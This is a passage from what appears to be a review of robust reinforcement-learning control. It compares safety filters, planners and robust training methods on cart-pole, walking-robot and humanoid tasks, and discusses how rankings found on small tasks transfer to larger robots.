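| Cart-pole, tracking | 0%, 23.9 | 35%, 28.4 | 18%, 2.5 | 33%, 3.4 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.4%, 32 | 12.5%, 31 | 0.7%, 1.7 | 1.5%, 3.8 |
| Walker | 37%, 66 | 78%, 778 | 13%, 131 | 3%, 33 |
| HalfCheetah | 83%, 191 | 98%, 979 | 98%, 978 | 98%, 977 |

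The filter has no violations on the cart-pole but ranks third of four on violations on Walker, a two-legged walking robot. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to the feet hitting the ground, which changes the speed too abruptly for the nearly linear model to predict. The margin *ρ* was about 0.001 on the cart-pole and the quadrotor, 0.70 on Walker and 1.78 on HalfCheetah. With *h* = 0.5 on Walker, the filter requires a predicted distance of at least 0.75, so the robot would have to become safer immediately, and its motors may not be able to do that.

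The formula implies that the condition becomes harder to meet once a robot is far over the limit, although the paper also argues that it becomes trivially easy. At *h* = −10, the formula requires a predicted value of at least −0.3, so the robot would have to lose nearly all of its excess speed in one step. The filter then has to relax the condition, which fits the frequent relaxations the study reports on both walking robots.

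The reported costs cast doubt on the filter's zero violation rate. On cart-pole balancing, the filter and plain SAC have the same cost, even though the filter supposedly never broke the limit and SAC broke it 23% of the time. On the walking robots, the violation rate of the other three methods is the cost divided by 1,000, but this doesn't hold for the filter. The paper also gives the smallest distance to the limit on cart-pole balancing as about 1.94, although a cart confined to within 0.2 m of the centre can't be more than 0.4 m from either limit. The filter's violations may therefore have been counted against a different limit from the other methods', and the code would need checking before anyone relied on the zero.

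The ranking on both measures changes with the size of the controlled system. The filter drops from first on the cart-pole to third on Walker when ranked by violations. When ranked by cost, it rises from joint last on cart-pole balancing to second on Walker and first on HalfCheetah, where its return was 70% lower than plain SAC's. The exact places on Walker are uncertain because each method had three training runs and the filter's violation rate there had a standard deviation of 23 points.

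The condition for success does seem to transfer, and it is more useful than the cart-pole ranking. Anyone can compute *ρ* from recorded data before training starts, and a value that is large compared with the usual distance to the limit is a sign that the filter will not work.

### Rankings across 102 tasks

In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) tested the same types of controller on 102 simulated tasks with up to 39 action dimensions. They applied five disturbances at once: observation noise, action noise, a sudden kick, changed gravity and an intermittent force. One controller plans ahead with a learned model. Another uses the policy network that guides this planner, but without planning. A third is a small network trained to copy the planner's decisions. The table shows average return for the first family of tasks and success rates for the rest.

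| Task family | Planner, undisturbed | Planner, disturbed | Guiding policy, disturbed | Copying network, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (mainly locomotion) | 820 | 616 | 390 | 405 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 84% | 51% | 49% | 47% |
| MyoSuite (simulated muscles) | 40% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| ManiSkill2 (object handling) | 65% | 66% | 63% | 17% |

The planner came first in all four families, so some rankings hold across very different plants. But its lead varied from clear to negligible, and the order of the other two controllers changed. The copying network did better than the other network on simulated muscles and much worse at handling objects. The confidence intervals for object handling extend over 50 points either way, so more tasks are needed to confirm that reversal. The planner also took about 27 milliseconds or more per decision, compared with 2 to 11 for the networks,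 and the simulators paused while it computed.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives evidence that a robust method still works on larger tasks. It tested its robust training method, BARPO, on smaller walking robots, though none as small a task as cart-pole, and then on a simulated humanoid. The humanoid has 348 observation variables, nearly 32 times as many as the hopping robot. BARPO again did well both undisturbed and under four kinds of attack. The researchers trained each method 17 times and reported the median policy, so a lucky run can't explain the result, although the median doesn't show how bad the worst runs were.

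### Pushing real humanoids

Hardware tests of humanoids have become common since 2025, but few measure the push well enough to place it on a robustness curve. *Booster Lab* (2026) used one of the more repeatable methods, releasing a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m so that it struck the robot, which recovered without falling. The paper estimates the impulse at up to about 50 N·s, which is all the momentum the ball gains over such a drop. The robot receives this much only if the ball stops dead on impact. It receives less if the ball keeps moving forward and more if the ball bounces back.

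People also push robots by hand, which is quick but hard to repeat. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) deals with this sensibly by alternating between the old and new planners from one push to the next, with the robot standing near a wall and a tilted surface it could lean on. The researchers could not measure the force, so they compared how fast the capture point moved away at the moment of the push. The averages for the two planners differed by less than 5%. The new planner shortened the average recovery time by 57% over ten pushes and by 29% in another round.

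Another round used pushes in random directions at random times, but its baseline was the pushes that had not triggered the planner. Weak pushes are presumably less likely to trigger it, so the baseline pushes may have been weaker on average. The earlier rounds avoided this problem by alternating the planners.

Other hardware evidence is more limited. *ADP* measured recovery carefully in simulation, but its pushes on the real robot were only a demonstration. *HAFO* ran on a real G1 in tasks that involved strong forces, but compared push directions only in simulation. None of these studies ran the same methods on a cart-pole, so they can't confirm or refute a ranking from a small task, though they show that learned humanoid policies can withstand substantial pushes.

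### What small tasks are good for

Cart-pole experiments are still useful, partly because they take little computation. Kushwaha and Biron trained each cart-pole policy for 150,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues trained each G1 humanoid policy for 147 million. The steps used to train one humanoid policy could train nearly 1,000 cart-pole policies, enough to settle a question about training seeds that three humanoid runs leave open.

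Small tasks also help researchers find faults quickly. A new method that can't balance a pole in a noiseless simulator probably has a bug or badly chosen settings, and researchers can learn this in minutes instead of after a week of humanoid training. The cart-pole is less reliable for judging whether a method is worth pursuing. RAAC, the risk-averse method, never learned to balance the pole but did nearly as well as the adversarial methods on the quadrotor, so researchers should explain a cart-pole failure before they discard a method.

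Failures are easier to diagnose on a cart-pole than on a humanoid because fewer things can go wrong at once. If a humanoid falls after a push, the cause might be a slipping foot, a motor at its limit, a late command or a poor choice of action by the policy, and several of these may occur together. On a cart-pole, a researcher can calculate the largest push that any controller could recover from, add a known delay, and see how much of the gap between that limit and the largest push the policy recovers from is due to the policy rather than the delay.

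The strongest reason to keep small tasks may be that they can be analysed exactly. The capture point, for example, came from a model with two state variables and is now used in rewards, planners and push measurements for robots with dozens of joints. An explanation of why a method worked on a small task can also be tested on a larger robot. If wide randomisation helped the cart-pole because it taught the policy to push back harder, then a humanoid trained that way should also react more strongly to the same lean. Checking a ranking of methods, by contrast, requires training every method on the humanoid.
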